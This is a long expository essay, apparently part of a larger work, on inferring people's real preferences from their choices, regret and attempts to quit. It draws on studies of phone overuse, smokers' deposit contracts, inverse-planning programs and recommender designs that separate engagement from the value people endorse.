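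In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) still give 31% as their estimate, which rises when they reweight the sample to resemble the American population. They note that platforms have changed since 2020, especially through the growth of short videos, and that their sample included only adults, with an average age of 34. They think the problem could be larger among teenagers, who may also get more out of social media.

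### Using too much of something valuable

The woman in the simplified example watches too much, but she is still 1.5 units better off than she would be with no videos. A limit of 2 hours would help her, and deleting the app would hurt her.

Before *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and two other economists studied what happens when people leave a platform altogether. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), they paid randomly chosen American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. This freed about an hour a day and raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, a small improvement. The users also spent less time on Facebook for some weeks afterward.

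Before the experiment, the median user asked for about $100 to stay off Facebook for four weeks. After four weeks away, people asked for less to stay off again, but typically still more than $80. They named a price for the coming month at a time when no particular post was tempting them, so it is hard to attribute the whole sum to temptation. Most of them probably valued Facebook a great deal.

The fall in the price is harder to interpret. Some people may have learned that they missed Facebook less than they expected, in which case the lower price is better informed. Others may have lost touch with friends and so had less to go back to. The price is also for leaving while everybody else stays. Allcott and colleagues cite work by Leonardo Bursztyn and others which finds that people may pay to keep a platform they would prefer did not exist, because they don't want to be left out while others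 use it.

Allcott and colleagues estimate a loss of $4.62 per person over three weeks from overuse alone, calculated in the same way as the half unit in the example. In the 2026 brief, they put the total loss at about $20 billion a year for American users. Estimates of what a single platform is worth to its American users run from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. These figures are rough, but they give designers good reason not to treat evidence of overuse as evidence that people want to leave.

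### Deposit contracts for smokers

Most smokers want to stop completely, so the researchers studying them offered a stricter device. For *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) worked with a bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao, whose staff approached 2,000 smokers in the street. The bank offered 781 of them, chosen at random, a savings account that paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals for six months. At the end, account holders took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and the bank gave everyone else's to charity.

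Only 83 of the 781 (11%) signed. They deposited an average of about 550 pesos ($11), roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes over the six months. Twenty-nine passed the test and the other 54 failed or did not take it, so about two-thirds lost their deposits.

The researchers compared everyone who was offered the contract, not just those who signed it, with smokers who weren't offered it, because people who sign may be keener to quit anyway. They also gave everyone a second test at twelve months, with a day or two's notice and no deposits at stake. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass, depending on how the researchers counted people they couldn't test. That is a large effect relative to the 9% or so to 15% of all participants who passed, but it amounts to roughly one extra success for every 20 or 30 offers.

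A bank employee visited each week to collect deposits, and some of the effect may have come from clients not wanting to smell of smoke in front of the employee. (The paper discloses that Karlan was also president of a company that sells commitment contracts.) The contract did not help everyone for long. Of the 29 who passed at six months, 15 failed at twelve. One woman who relapsed worked in a bar where customers kept offering her cigarettes. She told the researchers that fear of losing her savings had kept her from accepting them.

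### Does accepting a restriction show a wish to change?

People may accept a commitment device because they are confused or want to please whoever offers it. That could be why many people in Carrera and colleagues' gym study took both a contract to go more often and a contract to go less often. Some of the Filipino smokers may also have signed for reasons other than wanting to quit. About 12 of the 83 who signed had not said they ever wanted to quit, and one man told the researchers he had joined to save for his wife's cancer medicine.

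*Digital Addiction* is open to this objection too. The surveys asked people for their ideal screen time, showed them how to set limits and encouraged them to use their ideal times as the limits. Some may have complied out of politeness. Allcott and colleagues expect that the limit-setting tool would have had a smaller effect if they had only made it available. Before the study, only about 5% of participants had used any app to limit their phone use.

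But several features of the experiment make politeness or confusion an unlikely explanation for the whole effect:

- **Repeated choices.** Carrera and colleagues offered an unfamiliar contract once. Phone users lived with their limits for twelve weeks and could change them for the next day or give them up permanently, which only about 4% did. Most still had limits more than three weeks after the last survey.
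- **A price.** On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, close to the $4.62 that the model says overuse costs them. However, the researchers carried out the choices of only 0.2% of participants, so for nearly everyone the answer cost nothing.
- **A different test.** Participants also chose between the payment for using less and a fixed sum, as in the last row of the first table. Carrera and colleagues prefer this method. It gave an even higher estimate of the self-control problems that people saw in themselves.
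- **Agreement between measures.** People who set tighter limits also tended to value the tool more and to report more signs of addiction. Someone eager to please might do all of these things, so this is weaker evidence than the twelve weeks of use.

The experiment lacked the check that Carrera and colleagues used, which was to also offer a commitment in the opposite direction. Researchers could offer some people a tool for committing to more time on an app. If many took it, people's choice to set limits would be weaker evidence that they want to use the app less.

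Conversely, many people who might benefit from a restriction refuse it. About 72% of the smokers whom the bank offered a contract said they wanted to quit someday, but only about one in eight of those signed. Laibson (2015), in *Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?*, points out that theories of present bias predict a demand for commitment that we rarely see. In his model, people often turn commitments down because the drawbacks outweigh the benefits they expect. Some don't foresee that they will procrastinate, and others need flexibility because they can't tell in advance when they will be busy. Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, adds that people who don't foresee their own weakness may still join an organisation that restricts them, because its members have done well.

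Others accept a restriction that is too weak. *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2019) argues that offering commitment helps people who fully understand their self-control problem but may harm those who only partly understand it. The smokers who lost their deposits may be an example. All of them had opened their accounts with the minimum of 50 pesos, and most soon stopped adding to them. They may have thought that a small penalty would be enough, or they may have given up on quitting before they stopped paying in.

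*Digital Addiction* deals with refusals partly by comparing people's predicted use with their actual use, since someone who sees no need for a limit can still underestimate her use. Allcott and colleagues calculate from the 6-minute error that people fail to foresee about a quarter of their temptation. They also made some limits easier to accept by letting people extend them after a wait. They explain in the 2026 brief that a person who has to wait a few minutes may no longer feel the temptation when she decides, but can still get back into the app if she needs it.

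The estimate is probably too low because some people refused the tool, and it cannot remove temptation for people who never use it. Other calculations put the price of temptation at about $1 to $3 an hour, so $1.09 is near the bottom of the range. The guided setup and the projection from habit could make the 31% too high, and the experiment does not show which errors are larger.

### Whose judgement the 31% relies on

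In the model, what a person would choose in advance is right by definition, and any additional desire at the moment of use is temptation. The 31% is therefore an estimate of how far people depart from their own plans. Becker and Murphy would object that a plan is not automatically wiser than a choice made in the moment, and Bernheim and Rangel's general rule would not rank the two.

The planner could be wrong. Someone who sets a limit on Sunday may forget how much she enjoys talking to her friends on Instagram, much as the women who planned childbirth without pain relief may have underestimated the pain. If so, some of what the model counts as temptation is value she didn't foresee.

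The later surveys offer some independent support for the planner, because people's judgement looking back broadly agreed with their plan. People with the limit tool reported that their use was closer to their ideal and that their phone improved their life more. They were also less likely to report losing sleep or using the phone mindlessly. But the tool's effect on overall well-being was small (0.04 standard deviations) and could have been due to chance. The surveys also can't confirm the size of the gap, since someone can be glad to have used an app less without thinking that 31% was the right amount to cut.

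The average is also a poor guide to any one person. According to the 2026 brief, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A service that cut everyone's use by 31% would take away time some people were happy with and leave others far above what they had planned.

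## Estimating preferences from choices, regret and attempts to stop together

To estimate whether a woman still watching videos at midnight wants to be watching, a designer has to combine what she chose, what she said about it, and whether she tried to stop. The average gap of 31% isn't enough, because it doesn't describe her in particular. The usual method is to estimate how likely each piece of evidence would be if she wanted to be watching and how likely it would be if she didn't, then see which possibility fits the evidence better.

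### Inferring a preference from a walk to lunch

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that works backwards from choices alone. It considers a large number of imaginary people, who differ in how much they like each option, what they believe, how steeply they discount the future, whether they foresee changing their minds, and how often they slip at random. For each one, it calculates how likely that person would have been to do what the observer saw, and multiplies this by how plausible such a person seemed beforehand:

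P(person | actions) ∝ P(actions | person) × P(person)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Wants, beliefs and biases all belong to the same imaginary person, so evidence about one changes the estimates of the others.

In their main example, Alice is looking for lunch in a small area with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. She takes the shortest route to the café, passes a doughnut shop on the way, and goes in. If she had wanted a doughnut all along, she would have gone to the other branch, which was nearer. If she had preferred the café throughout, she would have kept walking. But her route makes sense if she preferred the café from a distance and didn't foresee that she would be tempted at the doughnut shop's door.

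An example with invented numbers shows how much we can infer from her walk. Suppose a reward d steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + d). A doughnut is worth 10 when she eats it and −8 one step later, so 2 in total. Lunch at the café is worth nothing at first and y one step later. The nearer doughnut shop is two steps away. The café is five steps away, and on the way there she passes the other doughnut shop after three steps.

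- At the start, the nearer doughnut is worth 10/3 − 8/4 = 1.33 to her and the café y/7. She sets out for the café only if y is more than about 9.3.
- At the door of the second shop, a doughnut is worth 10 − 8/2 = 6 and the café y/4. She goes in only if y is less than 24.

So the café must be worth between 9.3 and 24 to her, far more than the 2 she got from the doughnut, even though she ate the doughnut.

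Alternatively, Alice may be careless, may not have known about the nearer branch, or may prefer the second one. Her friend Beth reaches the café by a long detour that bypasses the doughnut shops. She may have been avoiding temptation, or heading for the noodle shop without knowing that it was closed. The program gives each explanation a probability.

Evans and colleagues asked 71 people to explain one of these walks in their own words, and they mentioned mistaken beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The program also ranked temptation lower, because temptation explains the walk only if the café's value falls within a narrow range. In a separate test, 120 people first saw evidence that the walker liked the café and knew the area, and then rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation.

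The last test was the closest to the smoker's case. Someone eats at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, taking Beth's detour to get there. The program gave a 59% probability that this person prefers the café. A version that assumed no present bias inferred a preference for doughnuts, with the café visit explained as a random mistake. Of 50 human judges, 54% thought the person preferred the café.

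This agreement only weakly supports the program. The judges' figure has a margin of error of 7 points, so they may have been split evenly. Their figure is also a share of people, while the program's 59% is a degree of confidence. And some judges may have chosen the café because they think people ought to eat vegetables. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement. More usefully, the work shows that a program can conclude that someone prefers the option they chose less often, provided it has a specific account of why they chose the other.

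### Learning the biases from data

Evans and colleagues built present bias into their program by hand, which is risky if a person's mistakes have another cause. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. She underestimated how long the work would take. A program that could explain her behavior only by present bias might infer that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete her draft so that she could do it again.

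They therefore tried to have a neural network learn both a person's goals and how the person plans. Behaviour alone can't separate the two, so they had to add assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the program already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks, or that the person is close to rational.

They tested this on 8,000 demonstrations by simulated people moving around small mazes with rewards on some squares. Some of these people were rational, and others were present-biased, short-sighted, or too confident or too cautious about where their moves would take them. Half of the types also made random slips. The score is the reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred goals, as a share of the most it could collect.

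| What the program assumed about the person | Average score |
|---|---|
| Plans the same way in every maze, with goals known for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations | 89.5% |
| Plans the same way in every maze, and is close to rational | 86.4% |
| Rational apart from random slips | 79.7% |
| Perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Plans the same way in every maze, and nothing more | 2.6% |

The program in the bottom row predicted behaviour well, but the goals it inferred were almost useless. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls, it predicted 72% of a rational person's moves, while the programs in the top two rows predicted 62% to 64%. A designer who picked whichever of these programs best predicted clicks would therefore get the one that was worst at inferring goals.

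Learning the biases improved the score, but the neural network also planned imprecisely, which lowered the score by about as much. Replacing the network with an exact planner raised the score for a rational person from about 87% to 98%. But when the same person also made random slips, the exact planner's score fell to about 9%.

These results come from simulated people in mazes, where misjudging someone's biases may do little harm. Shah told the podcast host Daniel Filan that the score depended mostly on finding the single most rewarding square, but nothing in a smoker's life corresponds to that square. The assumption that people plan in the same way everywhere is also doubtful for a smoker, who may be patient with her savings and impatient with cigarettes.

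More recent work has mostly returned to specifying the bias and estimating its strength. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) study drivers who overlook things. A driver who crosses a patch of ice may be willing to take the risk or may not have noticed the ice. They simulated 1,000 drivers with known goals and tried to recover each one's habits of attention from 125 trips. They could estimate a habit of ignoring traffic cones well, but a habit of ignoring parked cars less well. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that these drivers tended to notice parked cars whatever their habits. The method estimates only the bias and takes the goals as known, which is the easier half of the problem.

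Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that some fixed biases are undetectable from actions alone. Suppose a woman remembers half of her bad evenings with an app as good ones. If the app really pleases her 30% of the time, she will think it pleases her 65% of the time. She will then use it exactly as an unbiased person would use an app that pleased him 65% of the time, and an observer who sees only actions can do no better than guess which of the two they are watching. Asking about regret might not help either, because she would report few regrets.

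Biechy and colleagues have more success detecting confirmation bias, the habit of discounting evidence against what one already believes. An observer can make an option fail repeatedly and see who keeps choosing it. In simulations, this distinguished biased from unbiased users within 16 to 27 rounds. But the researchers think even 16 failures in a row would drive real users away, and they would prohibit fabricating results. They recommend testing people only with their consent and when little is at stake.

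### Adding regret and attempts to the smoker's purchases

None of these programs uses what people say about their own choices. The same method can also use regret and attempts to stop as evidence, as in this small example with invented probabilities. Suppose a designer considers only two hypotheses about a smoker, that she wants to smoke or that she wants to quit but is tempted, and thinks them equally likely at first.

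| Evidence | If she wants to smoke | If she wants to quit but is tempted | Second divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| She smokes today | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.947 |
| She voices regret | 0.20 | 0.85 | 4.25 |
| She tried to quit this year | 0.05 | 0.40 | 8 |

To combine the signals, he multiplies the probabilities in each column, then divides the "wants to quit" product by the sum of the two products.

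- Smoking alone gives 0.90 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 49%. He has learned almost nothing, because both kinds of smoker smoke.
- Smoking and regret give 0.765 / (0.19 + 0.765) = 80%.
- All three give 0.306 / (0.0095 + 0.306) = 97%.

If she voices regret but hasn't tried to quit, the probability that she wants to quit is 72%. Not having tried is only weak evidence that she doesn't want to, since 60% of smokers who want to quit don't try in a given year.

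Now suppose that people who want to smoke also voice regret 70% of the time, to please whoever is asking. With all three signals, the probability that she wants to quit falls from 97% to 90%. It stays that high only because she tried to quit, and without any information about attempts it would be 53%. A survey about regret is therefore of little use when people answer to please the interviewer.

#### When the signals are not independent

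Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if, among people who want the same thing, those who express regret are no more likely than the rest to try to quit. This is often false. For example, a frightening visit to the doctor could lead a contented smoker both to say she regrets smoking and to quit for a weekend.

In the extreme case, everyone who tries to quit also voices regret. The probability of seeing both is then 0.05 if she wants to smoke and 0.40 if she wants to quit, rather than the 0.01 and 0.34 found by multiplying. The estimated probability that she wants to quit falls to 0.36 / (0.0475 + 0.36) = 88%. The designer would get the same figure from her smoking and her attempt alone, so her regret adds nothing. But if contented smokers voice regret instead of trying to quit, few of them will do both, and seeing both is then stronger evidence that she wants to quit than it would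 be if the two were independent.

Repeated signals can cause much larger errors. If each attempt to quit multiplies the odds by 8, treating ten attempts as independent would multiply them by about a billion. But if all ten followed the same annual argument with her husband, together they should count for little more than one attempt.

Purchases have the opposite effect. Each day's smoking favours "wants to smoke" only very slightly, but there are many days. If the designer multiplies the evidence from each day as if the days were independent, 66 days of smoking outweigh both her regret and her attempt, and after a year the probability that she wants to quit is about one in 11 million. But he learns almost nothing from Wednesday's cigarette that he didn't learn from Tuesday's, because an addicted person is likely to smoke on both days whatever she wants. Overcounting repeated behaviour is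 probably the most serious risk for a company with thousands of clicks and three survey answers per user. It has to treat a long run of similar behaviour as roughly one piece of evidence, or the clicks will always outweigh the survey answers.

#### Where the numbers could come from

The designer can check some of his numbers against surveys. His first set implies that 52.5% of smokers voice regret, the average of 20% and 85%. In the surveys, between 71.5% and about 90% of smokers regretted having started. That is a somewhat different question, but the answers suggest that 52.5% is too low. Either more than half of smokers want to quit, or contented smokers voice regret more often than he assumed. Comparing anonymous answers with answers given to a doctor would help distinguish these explanations, which the total alone can't do.

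The result also depends on his initial estimate. If he had first put the chance that she wanted to quit at only 10%, the same three signals would raise it to 78%.

Better data might show that smokers fall into two groups, one of which expresses regret and tries to quit much more often than the other. Treating that group as the one that wants to quit would still be a normative assumption.

### A session that continues after she has had enough

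The smoker's calculation uses only whether she smoked. With online services, the designer also knows how long people stay, and Kleinberg and colleagues work out what that can reveal. In their model of a user with a thoughtful and an impulsive side, the thoughtful side's judgement counts as what she wants. Four numbers describe her and the feed:

- v is the average value of an item to her thoughtful side while she still wants more.
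- W is the value of whatever else she could be doing in that time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that her thoughtful side still wants another.
- p is the chance that an item hooks her impulsive side.

A session has two phases. In the first, she still wants more. She watches one item, then a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. The expected number of items is 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q), and each is worth v − W to her.

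In the second phase she has had enough, but she can leave only when an item fails to hook her. The expected number of extra items is p + p² + …, which equals p/(1 − p). They give her nothing, and each costs her W. Adding the phases together gives

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Her thoughtful side decides whether to open the app, and it foresees what will happen if she does. If the expected utility is negative, she stays away and both quantities are zero.

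Take v = 2 and W = 1, and compare two feeds, named after the party host's salad and chips.

| | Salad feed | Chips feed |
|---|---|---|
| q | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| p | 0 | 5/6 |
| Items she wants | 10 | 5 |
| Items after she has had enough | 0 | 5 |
| Session length | 10 | 10 |
| Utility | 10 | 5 − 5 = 0 |

The woman gains 10 from one feed and is no better off for opening the other, but a designer who looks at average session length would think the two equally good.

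#### Why she quits without warning

Suppose the designer of the chips feed started with p = 0 and kept making the items harder to turn away from, changing nothing else.

| p | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.84 | 0 | 0 |

Each change up to p = 5/6 looks like a success because sessions get longer. At p = 0.84, a session would last 10.25 items and leave her 0.25 worse off than staying away, so she deletes the app, right after her longest sessions. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the value that gives the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero utility. A designer who chooses p only to maximize session length will therefore leave her no better off than if she didn't use the app.

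Real users have different alternatives for their time, so a rise in p would drive away those with the best alternatives first, not everyone at once. Quitting also depends on foresight. Someone who underestimates how long she will stay on the app may keep opening it long after she would be better off without it. The basic model has no habits or relapses, but it does suggest one way that someone who has quit could return. If a friend sends her a video, she starts watching before her thoughtful side can refuse.

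A platform can also lengthen sessions in ways that leave people worse off without hooking them. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. With p = 0 and W = 1, a feed with v = 1.2 and q = 0.9 keeps the user for 10 items and gives her a utility of 2. A feed with v = 2 and q = 0.8 keeps her for only 5 items but gives her a utility of 5. She might have no trouble leaving the longer series and still wish it had been shorter.

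#### Data that would separate the two feeds

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several kinds of extra data. One is a survey after each session, to see whether people are happier after long sessions than after short ones. Their formulas give the average utility of a session of a given length:

| Session length | Salad feed | Chips feed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 item | 1 | 1 |
| 10 items | 10 | 0.3 |
| 30 items | 30 | −5 |

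Even a small survey could detect a difference this large, and the company could then decide how much to trust its much larger record of session lengths.

The company could also ask people how long they had wanted to stay. They would have wanted all 10 items on the salad feed but only 5 on the chips feed. The gap between how long they wanted to stay and how long they stayed measures p, but Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising it, because a person who never opens the app also has no gap.

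Some of the evidence is behavioural. If sessions get longer while fewer people open the app, p has probably risen. A suggested break also helps to tell the feeds apart, because people who still want more will carry on after it, while those who were only hooked will often leave. If autoplay lengthens viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably harder to turn away from. If more people choose to add breaks to their feeds after a change that raised engagement, the change has probably made them worse off.

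But someone who seems to be trying to quit a service may only be cutting back to change what its algorithm recommends. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes someone who wants calm music while she works and uses a service that earns more the longer she listens. If livelier music keeps her listening for 10 tracks at a time and calm music for 5, the service will switch to calm music only if she declines the livelier music more than half the time.

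### When the model of the person is wrong

Every method here relies on an account of how people behave, and the account is never quite right. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares how much a bias hinders inference with how much ignoring the bias does. When a program was given a simulated person's bias, it made fairly little difference which bias it was to how well the program inferred the person's goals. When the program wrongly assumed that the person was rational apart from random slips, it did much worse. For example, if a short-sighted person settles for a small reward nearby, such a program infers that they don't care much for the big one further off.

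The same mistake can produce odd descriptions of ordinary people. In the conversation with Filan, Shah imagined an observer who assumes that people always choose well, watching someone who wears a seatbelt and eats cake. The observer might conclude that she minds dying in a car crash but doesn't mind dying from the effects of eating cake. Filan objected that a person can want a long life and still eat some cake, which is a fair warning to designers against treating every pleasure as a bias.

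How much an error in the model of a person matters depends on where the model is wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a tiny error in the model can, in the worst case, cause a huge error in the inferred goals. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the average squared error in the goals is at most a constant multiple of the error in the model, so a more accurate model lowers the upper limit on the error in the goals. The main condition is roughly that making an option more rewarding never makes people less likely to choose it. They tested this with ten people landing a simulated spacecraft, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early. The closer the assumed model was to how these people flew, the more accurate the inferences about where they were trying to land.

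Hong and colleagues consider the worst case unlikely, because the errors would have to fall on exactly the actions that the observer recorded. A milder version is quite plausible for a feed, because a company records people mainly while they are using its service, when temptation distorts their choices most. The hopeful result also assumes that the right model would identify the person's goals, so it doesn't remove the need for a normative assumption.

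A designer can still look for signs that his account is wrong. One general test is to set aside some of the data on regret and attempts to stop, use all the other data to estimate what people want, and check whether the estimates predict the data he set aside. Each method also has its own warning signs.

| Method | What it assumes | How a wrong assumption would show |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues: inferring wants, beliefs and discounting together | The person's bias is one of those in the program | The program puts many choices down to random slips, but the slips keep happening at the same time or place |
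| Shah and colleagues: learning the planner | The person plans in the same way across tasks, and is close to rational or has some known goals | A planner learned on some tasks predicts badly on others, or people reject the goals it attributes to them |
| The smoker's calculation | There are two kinds of smoker, and regret and attempts are independent within each | More than 17.5% of smokers both voice regret and try to quit, or many fewer voice regret when the survey is anonymous |
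| Kleinberg and colleagues: the thoughtful and impulsive sides | Users foresee how long they will stay, and the items in a feed are much alike | People stay longer than they predicted, and keep returning to a feed that they say leaves them worse off |

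## Ranking feeds by what people endorse

A phone screen has room for only a few videos, so the designers of a video app have to rank videos by their estimates of what each user wants. Researchers have proposed rankings that use people's ratings, return visits or complaints, rather than assuming that clicks and watch time show what they want. A few teams have also given people feeds closer to what they say they want and measured how they reacted.

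### Worth and appeal

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each item two numbers for each user. Enrichment, u, is what the item is worth to her by whatever standard she really wants to meet. Temptation, v, is its immediate appeal. Kleinberg and colleagues model how long people stay, while this model is about which item they pick. She picks the option with the highest choice score:

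choice score = c × u + (1 − c) × v

Afterwards she may rate it, and her rating depends on a second score:

rating score = f × u + (1 − f) × v

Here c is the weight she puts on enrichment when she chooses, and f is the weight she puts on it when she rates. The main assumption is that f is larger than c, because people usually think harder about a rating than about a click. Temptation can still affect the rating.

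As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose c is ¼ and f is ¾. The designer can offer the user three videos, and the user will scroll through another app if none of them appeals to her enough.

| | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 10 | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Prank clips | 1 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Scrolling through another app | 1 | 6 | 4.75 | – |

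The documentary is worth the most and would get the best rating. But if the designer recommends it, she opens the other app, because 4.75 is more than 2.5, and she ends up with an enrichment of 1. If he recommends the prank clips, she watches them and also gets 1. If he recommends the science show, she watches it and gets 6. If he recommends all three, she picks the clips and again gets 1. An extra suggestion can therefore do harm, whereas in most theories of recommendation she would at worst ignore it.

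One of the three authors once ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix's DVD service and returned it unwatched four months later. The author finally watched it on a 15-hour flight with little else to do.

The best strategy in this model is to recommend, each time, the item with the highest value of

P(she picks it) × its enrichment + P(she doesn't) × the enrichment of what she does instead

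Anwar and colleagues call this rule "locally greedy" because it is based only on her next choice. They prove that it also gives the best total over a long series of choices, provided the platform knows everything except which alternative she will have each time.

Sometimes the rule favours a video that she will turn down. Suppose that on some nights her alternative is sleep, with an enrichment of 8, a temptation of 2 and so a choice score of 3.5. The science show would keep her up, and her enrichment would be 6 instead of 8. If the designer offers only the documentary, she goes to bed. Suppose sleep is the alternative on a share s of nights and the other app is the alternative on the rest. Recommending the documentary then gives her an average enrichment of 1 + 7s, and recommending the science show gives her 6, so the documentary is better when s is above 5/7.

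To use the rule, the designer needs the enrichment of each video, which he can't observe. If he knows c and f, he can work it out from the two scores. With the weights above,

enrichment = 1.5 × rating score − 0.5 × choice score

For the prank clips, this gives 4.5 − 3.5 = 1. The formula marks down videos that people choose more often than their ratings would predict.

But the weights are partly a normative assumption. If the designer believed that ratings reflect only enrichment, so that f is 1, he would conclude that the clips are worth 3. One person's choices and ratings fit either belief. He can make it safer to assume that f is 1 by asking for ratings the next morning, when f is probably higher than it is as the video ends.

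The evidence for the rule comes from simulations. With 1,000 simulated users and 250 items, the rule gave people more enrichment than ranking by clicks, by ratings, by enrichment alone or by temptation alone. When the alternatives outside the platform were tempting but poor, ranking by clicks did better than ranking by ratings because it kept people away from something worse. Anwar and colleagues also used real film ratings from MovieLens. Those data don't record what people were offered, so they simulated the offers and choices, and tested the rule on users who behaved as their model assumes. The results show that the rule works if real people behave that way, which nobody has yet checked on a live service.

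The model suits services where people pick from a menu, such as Netflix. It suits a feed less well when the next video plays automatically, because recommending a video is then nearly the same as showing it. The method for estimating the model's numbers also assumes that how tempting an alternative is has nothing to do with how enriching it is. There is reason to doubt this, since scrolling is often more tempting than sleep but less enriching.

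### Reading value from whether people come back

Most people rate few of the videos they watch, but a service can see every visit. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) proposes inferring value from when people return. "System 2" is another name for the thoughtful side in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. Agarwal and colleagues assume that an impulsive pull back to the app fades fast, while a session that was worth a user's time also makes them more likely to return, and this effect lasts much longer.

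In their model, a session raises the rate of later visits by

a₁b₁e^(−b₁t) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂t)

where t is the time since the session. The number a₁ is how many extra visits the session prompts through its pull, and a₂ is how many it prompts through its value. The numbers b₁ and b₂ are how quickly the two effects fade, and b₁ is larger.

Suppose b₁ is 4 and b₂ is 1, as in most of the paper's simulations, and time is measured in days. An evening of prank clips has an a₁ of 0.4 and an a₂ of 0.1, and an evening of science shows has an a₁ of 0.1 and an a₂ of 0.4.

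| Time since the session | Extra visits per day after clips | Extra visits per day after science shows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| One day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Two days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Each evening prompts half an extra visit in total, but the timing differs, so a designer who only counted visits would think the evenings equally good. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data, their method can separate the two effects if they fade at different speeds. The proof also assumes that what a user sees doesn't depend on when she visited before. An ordinary feed would violate this assumption because it changes in response to her visits.

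The researchers tested the method only on simulated users. Ranking by the inferred value gave those users nearly the most value possible. Ranking by value and pull together gave them about half as much, even when value and pull conflicted only slightly. One test used about a million sessions, which someone who opens an app 20 times a day would take 140 years to produce. They suggest pooling the records of people who behave alike, which would make the method more practical but less personal.

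#### When returning is a bad sign

A smoker also keeps coming back to cigarettes, and their pull lasts longer than a day or two. A method that treats lasting effects as value would rate cigarettes as very good for her. Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addiction. In their simulations, the method could hardly distinguish pull from value when both faded at the same speed.

The same could happen with a feed. Allcott and colleagues found that habits of use can last for weeks. When temptation has built up a habit, later visits may look like the lasting effect of something valuable.

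People also return because their friends are there, or because the app sent them a notification. And some services work so well that people stop needing them. Someone who uses an app to quit smoking may never open it again, and someone who finds a partner on a dating app should have no reason to come back.

A user's return is better evidence of value when nothing prompted it, when she could easily have gone elsewhere, and when she later says she was glad she came. If she has been trying to stop, a return should count for very little, and the designer should look at what she says about the visit.

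Companies may have a financial reason to overlook this. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how Pinterest, a service for collecting images, uses people's immediate behaviour to approximate their long-term value from it. Someone who closes an image within a second of opening it is less likely to save anything and more likely to leave immediately, so the system treats a very short look as a bad sign. The threshold is about one second for regular users and half a second for others, the points at which the chance of a further action rises sharply. This method is more careful than counting clicks, but one of its aims is to keep people coming back, and a system with that aim can't distinguish a loyal user from one who keeps trying and failing to quit.

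### Using one trusted signal to interpret the rest

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) used one action on Twitter (now X) to work out what the other actions there probably meant. Twitter let people press "See less often" on a notification about a tweet, and the researchers assumed that nobody presses it on something they value. They call an action whose meaning they assume in this way an anchor.

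In a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose Twitter sends 100,000 notifications and the designer starts by assuming that people value half of them.

1. Twitter also sends some notifications at random. The designer assumes that people value none of these, and finds that they open 20% of them. He infers that they also open 20% of the 50,000 unvalued notifications, which is 10,000.
2. People open 25,000 notifications altogether and press "See less often" on 400 of those. By assumption they valued none of the 400, so each press stands for 25 notifications that someone opened and didn't value.
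3. People reply to 2,000 of the tweets they opened and press the button on 8 of those. The 8 presses stand for 200 unvalued tweets, so people valued the other 1,800, or 90%.

The results were poor without the first step. People often open a notification to see what it is before they press the button, so presses are more common among opened notifications. A model that ignores this link wrongly treats opening a notification out of curiosity as a sign of dislike. The researchers used three days of data from millions of users to fit models with and without the link.

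| What the user did | Probability of value, ignoring the link | Probability of value, allowing for it |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the notification | 44% | 69% |
| Watched a video | 25% | 77% |
| Clicked a link | 32% | 84% |
| Replied | 57% | 93% |
| Stayed on the tweet for over 12 seconds | 25% | 95% |

Both models started from a 50% probability that the user valued an item, so the first implied that most of these actions were signs of dislike. The second also picked up differences that a designer might miss. If someone opened a notification from her phone's home screen and then spent a long time in the app, the probability that she valued the notification was 91%. If she was already in the app when she clicked on it, the probability after a long stay was only 64%, since she might have stayed anyway.

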